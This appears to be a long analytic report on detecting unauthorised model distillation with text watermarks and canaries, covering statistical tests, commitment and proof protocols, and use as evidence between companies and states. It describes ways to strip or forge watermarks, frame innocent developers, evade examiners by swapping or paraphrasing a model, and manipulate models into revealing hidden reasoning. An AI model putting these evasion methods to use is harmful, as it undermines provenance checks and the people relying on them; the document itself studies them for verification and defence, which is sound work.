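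Some products can return marked text without having trained on it. A chatbot that searches the web while answering may quote marked pages, so the verifier should turn search off if possible. A service may also secretly forward its customers' questions to the teacher. This is usually easy to recognise, because the mark is detectable within a few hundred tokens of the teacher's own text, while detecting it in a student's text usually takes many thousands.

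### How marked text reaches a developer that didn't seek it

A developer can collect watermarked text unintentionally, most obviously by crawling the public web. According to Anthropic, its watermark stays in text that people copy and paste, and may survive some editing, so a crawl of blogs, forums and code repositories will pick up watermarked text from Claude. The developer can't easily filter this text out, because it doesn't have the key and Anthropic's detector is open only to selected organisations.

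A developer may also download a collection of another model's answers. In 2024, Sander and colleagues noted that developers often fine-tuned on text from Bard, ChatGPT or Claude, and that researchers had already built sets of such text for many recent models. If the collection's description names the model that wrote the answers, the developer can hardly claim not to have known, even if it never had an account with the model's owner. But the developer may not know the answers came from that model if the description doesn't name it.

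Contractors are a third source. Developers pay people to write example answers, and some of those people use a chatbot instead. Sander and colleagues give this as an example of unintentional training on a model's output. The submitted text is fully marked if the contractor pastes each question into Claude and copies the reply, but carries very little of the mark if Claude only corrects the grammar.

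The mark can also arrive through another model. If company A distils Claude and publishes the resulting model, and company B trains on that model's answers, company B's model may pick up a trace of Claude's key even if company B never used Claude. In the 2020 experiments on marked images, a network distilled from a marked classifier showed such a second-hand trace. *BitMark* (2025), which studies watermarks for image generators, found that a second generator trained on marked images produced images with a detectable mark 99.7% of the time, at a 1% false-positive rate. A third generator trained on those images would therefore learn from marked data without using any images from the original.

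A model that picked up Claude's watermark second-hand, from another model's text, may look the same in a test as one trained partly on Claude's own text. Suppose company A trains a model only on Claude's text, and the preference for the key's tokens halves each time one model learns from another. A second model trained entirely on text from company A's model would then show about the same preference as one whose training text was half Claude's. The verifier would need four times as many tokens to detect either one as to detect a model trained only on Claude's text.

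Company B could also build on company A's weights. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and released them publicly. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was the main teacher in *Watermark Basins*. If R1's text had carried a watermark, the 1,200 students in each of that study's main experiments might have inherited traces of it, even though their training text came from the smaller model.

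### DeepSeek's statement about web data

DeepSeek has pointed to web text as a way its models could have learned from a competitor's. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek addressed this that September in the supplement to the *Nature* paper by Guo and colleagues. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces the passage.

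DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3-Base, the model underlying R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It added that "some web pages contain a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that this "may lead the base model to acquire knowledge from other powerful models indirectly". It also wrote that during the cooldown phase, the last part of pretraining, "we did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI".

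The two parts of the statement are compatible if "no synthetic data" means that DeepSeek did not deliberately add any. But the passage concerns only V3-Base, and developers who use a rival's answers usually do so in later fine-tuning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. This denial covers the reasoning examples, but R1 also trained on other material from V3's fine-tuning data, and Stanford CRFM found that DeepSeek had not fully disclosed how it obtained the data used to turn V3 into R1.

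If OpenAI's text had carried a watermark at the time, OpenAI could have helped check this account by running reading mode on V3-Base and R1, since DeepSeek published the weights of both. A trace in V3-Base would have fitted the explanation about web pages, while a trace only in R1 would have pointed to the fine-tuning data. Neither result would have shown whether the copying was deliberate, because a developer can deliberately add a rival's answers to its pretraining data, and contractors can unknowingly add them to its fine-tuning data. OpenAI only began introducing its text watermark in October 2026, so the test can't be run on its earlier text.

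### More marked text, and one key for everyone

Marked text from web pages will become a more plausible explanation for a positive test in models trained after August 2026. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, so even a developer in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude will find marked text on the web.

If one token in 1,000 of a future 15-trillion-token pretraining set came from marked Claude text on the web, the set would contain 15 billion marked tokens, more than twice the 6.5 billion estimated earlier for a campaign the size of MiniMax's. The one-in-1,000 share is only an illustration, and the real share will start out low because most text in a web crawl is older than the watermark.

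Text spread this thinly probably wouldn't produce a positive result. By the simple calculation in the previous section, a verifier would need to score about 340 million tokens to detect a marked fraction of 0.1%. But Claude's text won't be spread evenly. If Claude had written most of the pages about a new programming tool, a test on that subject could come back positive for a model whose developer had only crawled the web.

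The watermark can't show which of these routes the text took. Anthropic says neither the mark nor the key contains anything that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. An answer collected through a fraudulent account carries the same kind of mark as one a student posted on a forum.

The mark also doesn't show how much of the content came from Claude. When Claude translates a novel, it chooses every word, so the translation is fully marked even though a person wrote the story. A model trained on many such translations could test positive without learning much of what makes Claude valuable to a competitor.

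### Framing by someone else

A third party could make an innocent developer look guilty of deliberate copying. Anyone with access to the teacher can collect its marked text and publish it where the developer is likely to find it, for instance as a free fine-tuning dataset. The text might not have to come from the teacher. *DITTO* (2025) found that an attacker can imitate another model's watermark by first training a student on that model's output.

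An imitated watermark can appear in text that the teacher didn't write. The suspect's answers would still depend on the key, so the p-value could be small and correctly calculated even if the suspect had never trained on the teacher's text. Decoy keys wouldn't reveal the problem, for the same reason that they can't reveal copied prompts.

Someone trying to frame a developer would still have to get enough watermarked text into its training data. That would be hard with a pretraining set of trillions of tokens but much easier with a small fine-tuning set, especially if the developer uses public datasets without checking their sources. An accuser that holds the watermark key could produce watermarked text more easily than anyone else.

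### What a strong trace adds

An accuser may reply that stray text from the web couldn't leave such a strong trace. The basin test provides some support for this. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected over 90% of students when 75% of their training text was marked, but about 1% when 10% was marked. A positive result is therefore about 90 times as likely after heavy exposure as after light exposure. Even if light exposure were ten times as common, a positive result would still be about nine times as likely to come from heavy exposure as from light exposure.

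These figures come from small student models, and nobody knows where the boundary is for a commercial model. The p-value doesn't directly measure the marked fraction, because it also depends on how many times the student trained on the text.

Heavy exposure also doesn't prove intent. One model's answers may make up all of a shared dataset, or all the work of a contractor who relies on a chatbot. A strong trace is good evidence that the developer did more than crawl the web, but it doesn't show whether the developer ran thousands of fraudulent accounts or just downloaded a dataset.

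*Watermark Basins* notes that a positive result also indicates the subject in which the suspect's text carries the mark. This can help in judging whether the copying was deliberate. If a rival's accounts had asked almost entirely about one kind of engineering problem, a trace found only in that subject would fit the accusation better than one spread over many subjects. However, a public dataset on the same kind of problem would produce the same pattern.

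### Separate keys for suspicious accounts

The teacher's owner could narrow the possible routes by using a second key only for accounts it suspects of distillation. If the suspect model shows a trace of the second key, its training data must have included text from those accounts or an imitation of it. Xu and colleagues similarly propose marking only the answers to suspicious requests.

Comparing the two keys would strengthen the argument. Suppose the company uses the second key for one in every 1,000 tokens it sells. If customers' text reached the web at random, a developer would collect about 1,000 tokens marked with the ordinary key from the web for each token marked with the second key. A stronger trace of the second key than of the ordinary key would then be very hard to explain by web crawling.

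But text doesn't leak at random. A researcher building a public dataset sends thousands of similar prompts on a narrow subject, just as a rival collecting training data does. The company might flag that researcher's account and then find the second key's watermark in every model trained on the dataset. A flagged account might also belong to a reseller, and any of its other customers could publish the answers.

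Giving every account its own key would be more precise but much harder to test. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February 2026 averaged about 700 exchanges each. Under the earlier assumptions about length and filtering, each account would supply about 350,000 marked tokens, or less than 0.004% of a 10-billion-token fine-tuning set. That is far below any marked fraction in the watermark experiments. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% while testing 24,000 keys, the company would also need a p-value below about 4 in 10 million for any single key.

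One key for a group of related accounts is more practical, but the company would still have to identify the group before most of the text was collected. A group key would also conflict with Anthropic's current assurance that its key reveals nothing about users or organisations, because a match would show which group of accounts had received the text.

### A canary for one account

A planted canary can identify a single account more easily than a watermark can. Suppose the owner gives each of 20,000 accounts its own random nine-digit number, all with the same trigger. If the verifier prompts an innocent model 20 times, the chance that any answer matches any account's number is at most 20 × 20,000 in a billion, or 1 in 2,500. If the verifier names one account in advance, the chance falls to the 1 in 50 million calculated earlier for a single number.

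It is harder to get the student to learn the number. The students in the trace-rewriting experiment were trained on about 520 traces with the planted equation. An account with 700 exchanges would have to receive the canary in most of its answers to supply that many copies, which would make the canary easy to notice. Even then, the copies would make up a much smaller share of a commercial training set than of the experiment's. Canaries are therefore better suited to accounts that collect a lot of text.

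A match shows that text served to the account reached the suspect model's training data, but not how it got there. The account holder may have sold the answers to a data broker, who resold them to the developer. Microsoft made a similar point in response to Google's search test, saying that the information had come from customers who had agreed to share their clicks.

### Account records

The accuser needs evidence about the people involved to show that the developer knew what it was collecting. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, with some corroboration from other companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that the metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model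 within 24 hours of the model's release.

If these attributions are correct, they are much better evidence of deliberate collection than a watermark. A web crawl can't explain thousands of similar prompts from accounts linked to a developer's staff. But the records show only that someone collected the answers. The developer might have used them to compare products, or later left them out of training.

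A watermark or canary can fill that gap. If the records link a group of accounts to a developer, and its next model carries a watermark key or canary used only for those accounts, the developer would have to explain both how its staff came to collect the text and how the text got into its model. Attribution remains a weakness, because an IP address may belong to a reseller and an employee may have acted without the company's knowledge.

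### Which rule the developer broke

Even deliberate training on another model's answers isn't always wrong. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but it accuses the three developers of using fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its regional restrictions. Anyone who opens an account agrees to those terms, while a developer that found the same text on a public web page may have made no agreement with Anthropic.

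Sander and colleagues note that training on another model's text could make the student a derivative work of the teacher, which in copyright law means a work based on an earlier one. A p-value can help establish that the student trained on the text, but it doesn't show whether the law treats the result as a copy. A court would have to decide that from the law and from what the student took.

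## Can an accuser convince someone who does not trust it?

The owner of a teacher model has an interest in the result of its own test. It also holds the key, and often the only record of what the suspect model wrote. Before relying on a positive result, a judge, a regulator or the accused company would want to check four things:

- The owner fixed the key before it examined the suspect.
- It used that key to mark the answers it sold.
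- It tested the model that is in dispute.
- It ran the calculation it describes.

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have published a decision evaluating a watermark or canary test of a suspected student model. So there is no accepted way to prove the results of such a test to someone who does not trust the accuser, but cryptography provides some of the tools.

### Choosing the key after the fact

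An innocent model's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so someone who tries a million keys on its answers should expect one of them to give a p-value of about one in a million. A dishonest accuser could then claim to have used that key from the start. This would take little computation with token counting. Cheating is even easier with the basin test, because one of the 1,000 keys in its bank has to rank first. An accuser who can wait until after the test to name its production key can always report a p-value of 0.001.

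The owner can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the key in advance. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called its hash, and always gives the same string for the same file. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the owner to one key without revealing it. When the owner later reveals the key, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash.

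A full protocol could work as follows:

1. The owner picks a long random secret and publishes its hash. A neutral party then publishes a random number. The key is the hash of the secret and the number together, so neither side can choose it.
2. The owner also publishes the watermark's algorithm and the exact test it will run. It puts everything on a public bulletin board that records the date, an option that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, suggest for commitments of this kind.
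3. The owner marks its answers with the key. Meanwhile, outsiders buy some ordinary answers and store them with their dates.
4. The owner retires the key and switches to a new one, drawn in the same way.
5. A neutral examiner puts unmarked questions to the suspect model and publishes a hash of its answers.
6. The owner reveals the old key. Outsiders check it against the published hash and look for its mark in the answers they stored.
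7. A neutral party draws the decoy keys, and several groups rerun the test on the same answers from the suspect.

The stored answers show that the key was in production. A few dozen should be enough, because the watermark is easy to detect in the teacher's own text. They can even make up for a missing commitment, because nobody could find a key that strongly matches thousands of tokens of old text, even by trying a trillion keys. But this works only if the algorithm was public in advance, since otherwise the owner could design one to fit the text.

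Step 7 is harder for the basin test, which needs new text from the teacher under every decoy key. Because the owner knows which key is real and could treat it differently, a neutral party would need to run the teacher itself or use an interface that accepts any key. Checking a sample would take less work. According to *Watermark Basins*, a finished bank of 1,000 keys takes up only 31.2 mebibytes, so the owner could easily share it. Outsiders could then rebuild 20 randomly chosen entries in nine hours on one graphics processor.

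### False claims with genuine dates

Step 1 needs the neutral party's random number as well as the commitment. The commitment stops the owner from changing its key, but an owner that chooses its evidence alone can choose evidence that would incriminate almost anyone.

Liu and colleagues showed with image classifiers that a dishonest accuser can make an independently trained model look like a copy. In the ownership tests they studied, an accuser shows a judge a set of images that its own model and the suspect model label in the same unexpected way. To make cheating as hard as possible, the researchers required the accuser to commit to the images before the suspect model existed. Their dishonest accuser altered images slightly so that its own model mislabeled them, then registered these mistakes as the model's distinctive mark. Alterations that fool one model often fool others trained for the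 same task, so models that had copied nothing made the same mistakes.

The researchers surveyed 16 schemes for proving model ownership and attacked five of the best known. False claims succeeded against all five in realistic settings, and also against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image service. *FIT-Print* (2025) found that existing fingerprinting methods, which identify a model by its responses to chosen inputs, are also vulnerable to false claims.

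A text watermark with a truly random key avoids this attack, but an owner who picks the key could still cheat. Some keys flag innocent models more often than others, so the owner could try 1,000 keys on public models and commit to the one that flags the most. The owner of a canary could likewise plant an answer that many models would give anyway. Drawing the key or canary jointly with a neutral party prevents both.

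### What it costs to reveal a key

*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that if a provider publishes its detection method, nobody has to trust the provider not to issue false positives. But publishing the method also lets others imitate or remove the watermark.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps an attacker remove watermarks from a model's answers or forge them onto answers written by people. The attacker had no detector, a detector that returned only yes or no, or one that gave a score for every token. Someone who holds the key can compute those scores, so the last column shows how much revealing the key would help an attacker. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded against single-key Gumbel-max, with a detector set to a 0.1% false-positive rate.

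| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark by rephrasing | 70.4 | 81.4 | 99.9 |
| Remove it by changing 10% of the words | 1.5 | 1.6 | 72.2 |
| Forge the mark by rephrasing | 0.0 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Forge it by changing 10% of the words | 0.2 | 0.3 | 56.3 |

Rephrasing removes most marks even without the key, so the greater danger in revealing a key is forgery. A rival who has a key that is still in use could also remove the mark from the teacher's answers with few changes before training on them.

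Retiring the key before revealing it protects later text, which carries a different mark, but not old text. Once the old key is public, anyone can add its mark to a new passage, so the provider can no longer use that key to recognise its older answers reliably. This is a problem for a company that marks text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The order of steps 5 and 6 also matters. If the owner revealed the key first, the suspect's operator could remove the mark from its answers before the examiner collected them.

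Changing keys also weakens the evidence for each key. If the owner uses a new key every three months and a rival collects answers evenly over a year, each key marks a quarter of the text. By the earlier blending argument, the verifier then needs 16 times as many tokens to detect any one key as it would if the owner had used the same key all year. Adding up the scores for all four keys reduces this to four times as many.

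### Testing without giving up the key

The owner could instead give the key to an examiner whom both sides accept. This is probably the easiest option for a court, and it works with any of the tests. Everyone else then has to trust the examiner's honesty, competence and computer security. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) describes the risk that a key disclosed at a court's request will reach someone who wants to remove the watermark.

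A detection service keeps the key on the owner's computers. Anthropic's detector works this way, and the company plans to widen access beyond the private preview. Most people still can't test for the mark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). The service checks individual texts and files, but a test for distillation has to combine faint evidence from thousands of answers. Anthropic also warns that even a positive result for a text is "not fully conclusive" about its origin.

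An examiner could test such a service without seeing the key by sending it unlabelled batches of answers, for example one from the suspect and 19 from models known to be innocent. A service that was only guessing would pick the suspect's batch one time in 20 on average. The test would expose honest errors, but a dishonest owner could study the suspect's writing style in advance and recognise its batch without using the watermark.

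#### Proving the score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the owner would prove that it knows a key matching the published hash, and that this key gives a stated number of green tokens in a given text. Duan and colleagues built such a system by breaking watermark detection into hashing, comparison and addition, then writing each operation as a set of equations. The proof shows that the owner's key satisfies all of them. A false count has a negligible chance of passing verification, and anyone can calculate the p-value from a verified count.

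For a text of 2,000 tokens, one server took about 30 seconds to prepare and produce the proof for a green-list watermark and 175 seconds for SynthID-Text. Checking the proof took no more than two seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the text's length, the 600,000 tokens scored in the 2024 black-box test would take about 2.5 hours for the green list and 15 hours for SynthID-Text, which is practical for a legal dispute.

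However, the provider has to prepare for such proofs before it marks any text, because the pseudorandom functions in existing watermarks would make them very slow. Duan and colleagues replaced these functions with hash functions designed for such proofs, but they tested only the detection of marked text, not of models trained on it. A proof for a student model would also have to cover the rules that leave out repeated and copied windows. For the basin test, it would have to cover gradients through a model with billions of weights as well, which would take far more computation.

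*Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) applies the same idea to programs. It fixes in advance the network that reads the watermark, so the owner can't swap in a more favourable one without invalidating the proof.

Neither kind of proof establishes where the text came from. An accuser could submit its own teacher's answers, claim that they came from the suspect and produce a valid proof that they carry the mark, so a neutral party still has to collect the answers.

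#### Watermarks that anyone can check

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a digital signature in the text, so the detector doesn't need to be secret. The provider creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. To embed each bit, the software generates short blocks of text until one hashes to the right bit. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

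Signatures are fragile, though. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), the number of tokens that must survive intact for the scheme's guarantee to hold depends on the block length and the signature length. With 16-token blocks and a 256-bit signature, the formula gives 2 × 16 × 257, or about 8,200 tokens. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. *DHMark* (2026), a later scheme backed by a public registry, claims only to show that a text contains evidence its issuer authorised, so the rest of the document could still have been changed.

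A more basic problem for detecting distillation is that a student trained on signed text shouldn't be able to write new text with valid signatures. If it could, the signatures would be forgeable and therefore untrustworthy. A signature could prove that an answer found in a rival's training files came from the teacher, but it couldn't reveal the training from the student's own answers.

Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of an ordinary watermark instead. The software marks a random half of the tokens with a public key and the rest with a private one. Anyone can test a text with the public key, and the provider can also test it with the private one. Genuine text should score about equally under the two keys, so a large gap suggests someone used the public key to tamper with it. To see how large a gap chance would produce, the provider takes the difference between the two scores at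 each token and randomly flips the signs of these differences many times. This method caught most ordinary forgeries. But when attackers had token scores and tried to keep the gap small, up to 45% of their forgeries passed both tests.

The same split could let outsiders test a suspect model without the owner's help, and the owner couldn't choose the public key after the fact. But a student trained on such text would prefer the public key's tokens only about half as strongly, so outsiders would need about four times as much text. A rival could also use the public key to strip that half of the mark before training. Milis and colleagues tested the split only on passages of text, so how well it would work on student models is unknown.

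### Making sure it is the right model

When a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them and repeat the test once the key's owner has revealed it. Testers can compare hashes of their copies to confirm that they have the same model. The developer can release a new version but can't alter copies that others already hold. The accuser can't secretly alter the model either, because its hash would no longer match that of the developer's release.

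A closed model's operator controls everything the examiner sees. The operator could recognise the examiner's account and answer with a different model, or have another model paraphrase every answer. Rephrasing alone removed the mark from 70% of the teacher-written passages in the table above, and the trace in a student's text is much fainter even before rephrasing. The operator may also replace the model during the dispute for ordinary commercial reasons.

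The examiner can make evasion harder by collecting answers before the accusation becomes public. Liu and colleagues point out that a judge needs only ordinary access to the suspect model's programming interface, and the model's owner needn't know about the test. Several groups could collect answers through separate accounts at the same time and compare them. The comparison wouldn't help if the operator paraphrased everyone's answers, but that would make the service slower and more expensive for all its customers.

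A court could instead order the developer to hand over the weights. If the developer had published a hash of them at release, the court could check that it received the same file, but not that the public service had used it. To test that, the examiner can run the saved answers through the weights and see whether the model gives each token roughly the probability expected for its own writing. A completely different model would usually give the answers lower probabilities. However, a lightly retrained copy might pass, and even light retraining could weaken the mark.

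## Could the tests serve as evidence between states?

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, they wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

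US officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. The official said the Chinese side was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

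Sanctions and export restrictions could depend on the evidence. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as writing that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that crosses the line into theft. American firms need a licence to supply a company on the Entity List.

### What the public evidence consists of

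None of the public evidence appears to rest on a watermark or a canary. The fullest account of that evidence is *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It sorts the signs of distillation into four groups: what users ask for in their prompts, who holds the account, where the traffic comes from and how the account is used over time. Companies collect all of these on the teacher's side. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, also describes activity on that side, where people manipulated its models into revealing hidden reasoning. These records of what someone took from the teacher don't show what a student learned from it.

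Comparing the abilities of US and Chinese models doesn't fill this gap. Remler and Hayum point out that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Chinese models may have been distilled from American models, since skills in science and programming may be easier to extract, but the pattern would make equal sense if their developers had focused limited resources on the most useful skills.

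Some developers have published evidence that they trained their models on another model's text. AsiaOne describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. A watermark test could add little to that disclosure. But the paper covers only particular models, and doesn't show that Alibaba distilled Claude through fraudulent accounts.

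The three agencies go further and link particular teachers to particular students. They write, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi-K3. In their entries on Moonshot and DeepSeek, they don't explain how they reached these conclusions. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the tactics described in the advisory, including fraudulent accounts, resellers and prompts that draw out hidden reasoning, but mentions no test of a student model.

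An inconsistency in the agencies' account shows why outsiders might want evidence they can check. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after that period and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and been careless with the dates, but readers can't tell whether that is what happened.

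Google might be able to test part of the accusation. The same list includes preview versions of Gemini 2.5, and Aaronson writes that Google had put its watermark into all its Gemini text models. If the text DeepSeek collected was watermarked, Google could run reading mode on DeepSeek's published weights. No such result appears to be public. A negative result would be only weak evidence against the accusation, because the published version of SynthID-Text uses a four-token window, and windows of that length left only a faint trace in the 2024 experiments with other watermarks.

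The agencies also recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, with the stated aim of making distillation less rewarding. SecureWorld's examples are shallower reasoning, alternative correct solutions and changes of style. If a secret key determined which correct solution or style was used, the alterations could also serve as a mark. This might answer part of The Next Web's objection that wrongly suspected customers would unknowingly get worse answers, since a mark doesn't have to make an answer worse.

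### Accusing a foreign developer

A watermark would let the accuser examine the student model as well as the accounts. If the student's weights are public, the accuser can do this without the developer's cooperation. CNAS notes that the large American cloud companies host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so copies of some suspect models are already on US servers. The teacher's owner could test them, then retire its watermark key and publish it so that researchers elsewhere, including in China, could repeat the test.

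Account records are harder to share. Remler and Hayum want the NSA to tell AI companies more about who is behind suspicious accounts without revealing its sources and methods. They also want US diplomats to press the governments of places where resellers operate. Their scans found many of the resellers' servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. An official in Singapore would have to take much of the intelligence on trust, but could have local scientists rerun a watermark test.

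The tactics the agencies describe would weaken the trace, though. The agencies write that the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and try to take the best capabilities of each American model. If a student's marked text came from several teachers, each with its own key, the trace of each key would be fainter, as it is when one owner changes keys. The owners could partly make up for this by each testing the published weights and combining their p-values with Fisher's method, which wouldn't require them to exchange customer data.

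A developer may also lack its model's original answers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer. Anthropic would then have to test without the logs, which requires a larger share of the training text to be marked.

Better defences also leave less to detect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Under the earlier assumptions, a campaign the size of the one attributed to Alibaba would supply 88% of a fine-tuning set without such a cut, and between 7% and 43% with it.

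Those assumptions may be too low. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, while the earlier estimate assumed that Claude wrote 1,000. Lambert's figure may include text that the customers sent, which wouldn't carry Claude's watermark.

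If published weights led to sanctions, developers would also have a reason to stop publishing them. The accuser would then have to rely on black-box tests, which are weaker and easier for the suspect's operator to evade.

Even a clear positive result, such as a trace of Claude's key in a Chinese model, would be evidence about a company and couldn't show what officials in Beijing knew. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they inferred this without direct evidence of state direction. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

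### Checking an agreement that limits training

Watermarks could also serve as evidence if states agreed to limit AI training. Suppose several governments bar training more powerful models but let companies keep selling existing ones. A company could use a permitted model to write millions of worked solutions, then train a new model on them. The training need not be large. In the TextSeal experiment, a few thousand traces were enough to make a small student model much better at school mathematics.

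Proposals for verifying AI agreements look mainly at what the computers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model. Inspectors could watch for repeated changes to the weights in a computer's memory, since training changes them and inference doesn't. The paper rates this as moderately feasible within about three years. It gives a low rating to checking how precisely the computer stores its numbers, because developers also train large models at low precision.

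*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors could repeat parts of the declared work. For training, they would pick two consecutive saved copies of a model at random and check that the declared data and code turn the earlier copy into the later one. For inference, they would rerun a random sample of prompts.

These checks don't establish where a model's answers go afterwards. A teacher model does the same computation whether it is helping a customer with algebra or writing a training set. Its weights don't change in either case, and rerunning the prompt would confirm the answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses synthetic data in connection with a different risk, that a developer might use artificial examples to falsify the record of a training run.

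A watermark could connect permitted inference to forbidden training. It would be easiest to use where inspectors can repeat part of a declared run, because they would then have the training text. They could check that text with an ordinary detector, which often needs only a few hundred tokens, instead of looking for a faint trace in the student. Testing the student would matter more when the developer withheld its training data or declared data it hadn't used.

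For the tests to serve as evidence between states, every company covered by the agreement would have to mark its text, including code and anything sold through an API. OpenAI's API currently leaves the mark off by default, and providers can choose long watermark windows. The agreement would have to require a short window, and the companies would have to accept the risk of more repetitive text.

A joint body would also need the keys, or a way to run tests with them. Governments might resist this, because a key lets its holder recognise text from a company's model. A foreign inspector could use it to tell which of a ministry's published documents an AI had written. Anyone with the key could also forge or strip the mark. Milis and colleagues propose dividing the watermark between two keys. The company could then keep one key from the joint body, but the joint body would need more text from the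 suspect.

Inspectors would have to run each new model, preferably with access to its weights. The developer could allow this on an isolated computer at its own site, so the weights wouldn't leave the building. But the inspectors would first have to know that the model existed. A developer could submit one model for inspection and keep another for its own use.

Finally, the parties would have to agree on what counts as a violation. If the joint body tested 100 new models a year against the keys of ten providers, it would need a threshold of about 10^−5 for each test to keep the yearly chance of any false accusation below 1%. Reading mode reached that level in 2024 with 5% marked text and no logs. To reach it, the basin test would need 100,000 keys per teacher, which would take about 45,000 GPU-hours.

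A p-value makes a poor legal limit on its own, because it shrinks as inspectors score more tokens even if the model hasn't changed. The parties could instead fix the number of tokens and limit how strongly the model may prefer the tokens that the watermark key selects. They would have to revise that limit as more marked text reached the web and entered everyone's training data.

### When a state runs its own teacher

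A state that controls the teacher model can turn the watermark off. The green list, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text all work in the software that picks the tokens, so the same model can generate equally useful text without a watermark. Developers can train a watermark into the weights, as Gu and colleagues did, but whoever holds the weights could weaken it with further training.

| Source of the training text | Is the text marked? | What a test of the student could find |
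|---|---|---|
| Another country's model, through its public service | Yes, if the provider complies | A trace, if the student used enough of the text |
| The state's own model, on declared servers | Yes, if inspectors check | A trace, if the student used enough of the text |
| The state's own model, on hidden servers | No | Nothing |
| An open-weight model, run privately | No, if the user leaves marking off | Nothing |

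On declared servers, inspectors could run the detector on a sample of the logged answers to check whether the watermark was on. Other parts of the verification system would have to find hidden servers or detect their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that one actor could split a large job among apparently separate customers of a cloud company.

A positive result would still be useful, but a negative one would give almost no assurance about a state that has its own capable model. That would be a serious weakness in an agreement, since each party mostly wants to know that the others are complying. The tests would be better at catching a company that distils another country's commercial service than a government that sets out to evade them.

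### Comparison with nuclear test monitoring

States have relied on statistical measurements of one another before, for example to detect nuclear tests. An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, which distant stations can record without the testing state's consent. When North Korea tested a device of less than a kiloton in October 2006, more than 20 seismic stations in an international network registered it. A state can weaken the waves by setting off the explosion in a large cavity, but it can't eliminate them. A watermark, by contrast, exists only if someone puts it into the text, and in an accusation between states that would be a company in the accusing state.

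The network belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which still hasn't entered into force. The plan includes 170 seismic stations around the world, and others that detect low-frequency sound or sample the air for radioactive material. A centre in Vienna makes the data available to all member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The closest equivalent for watermarks would be a shared archive of suspect models' weights, retired keys and test software that any member could use to recompute a result.

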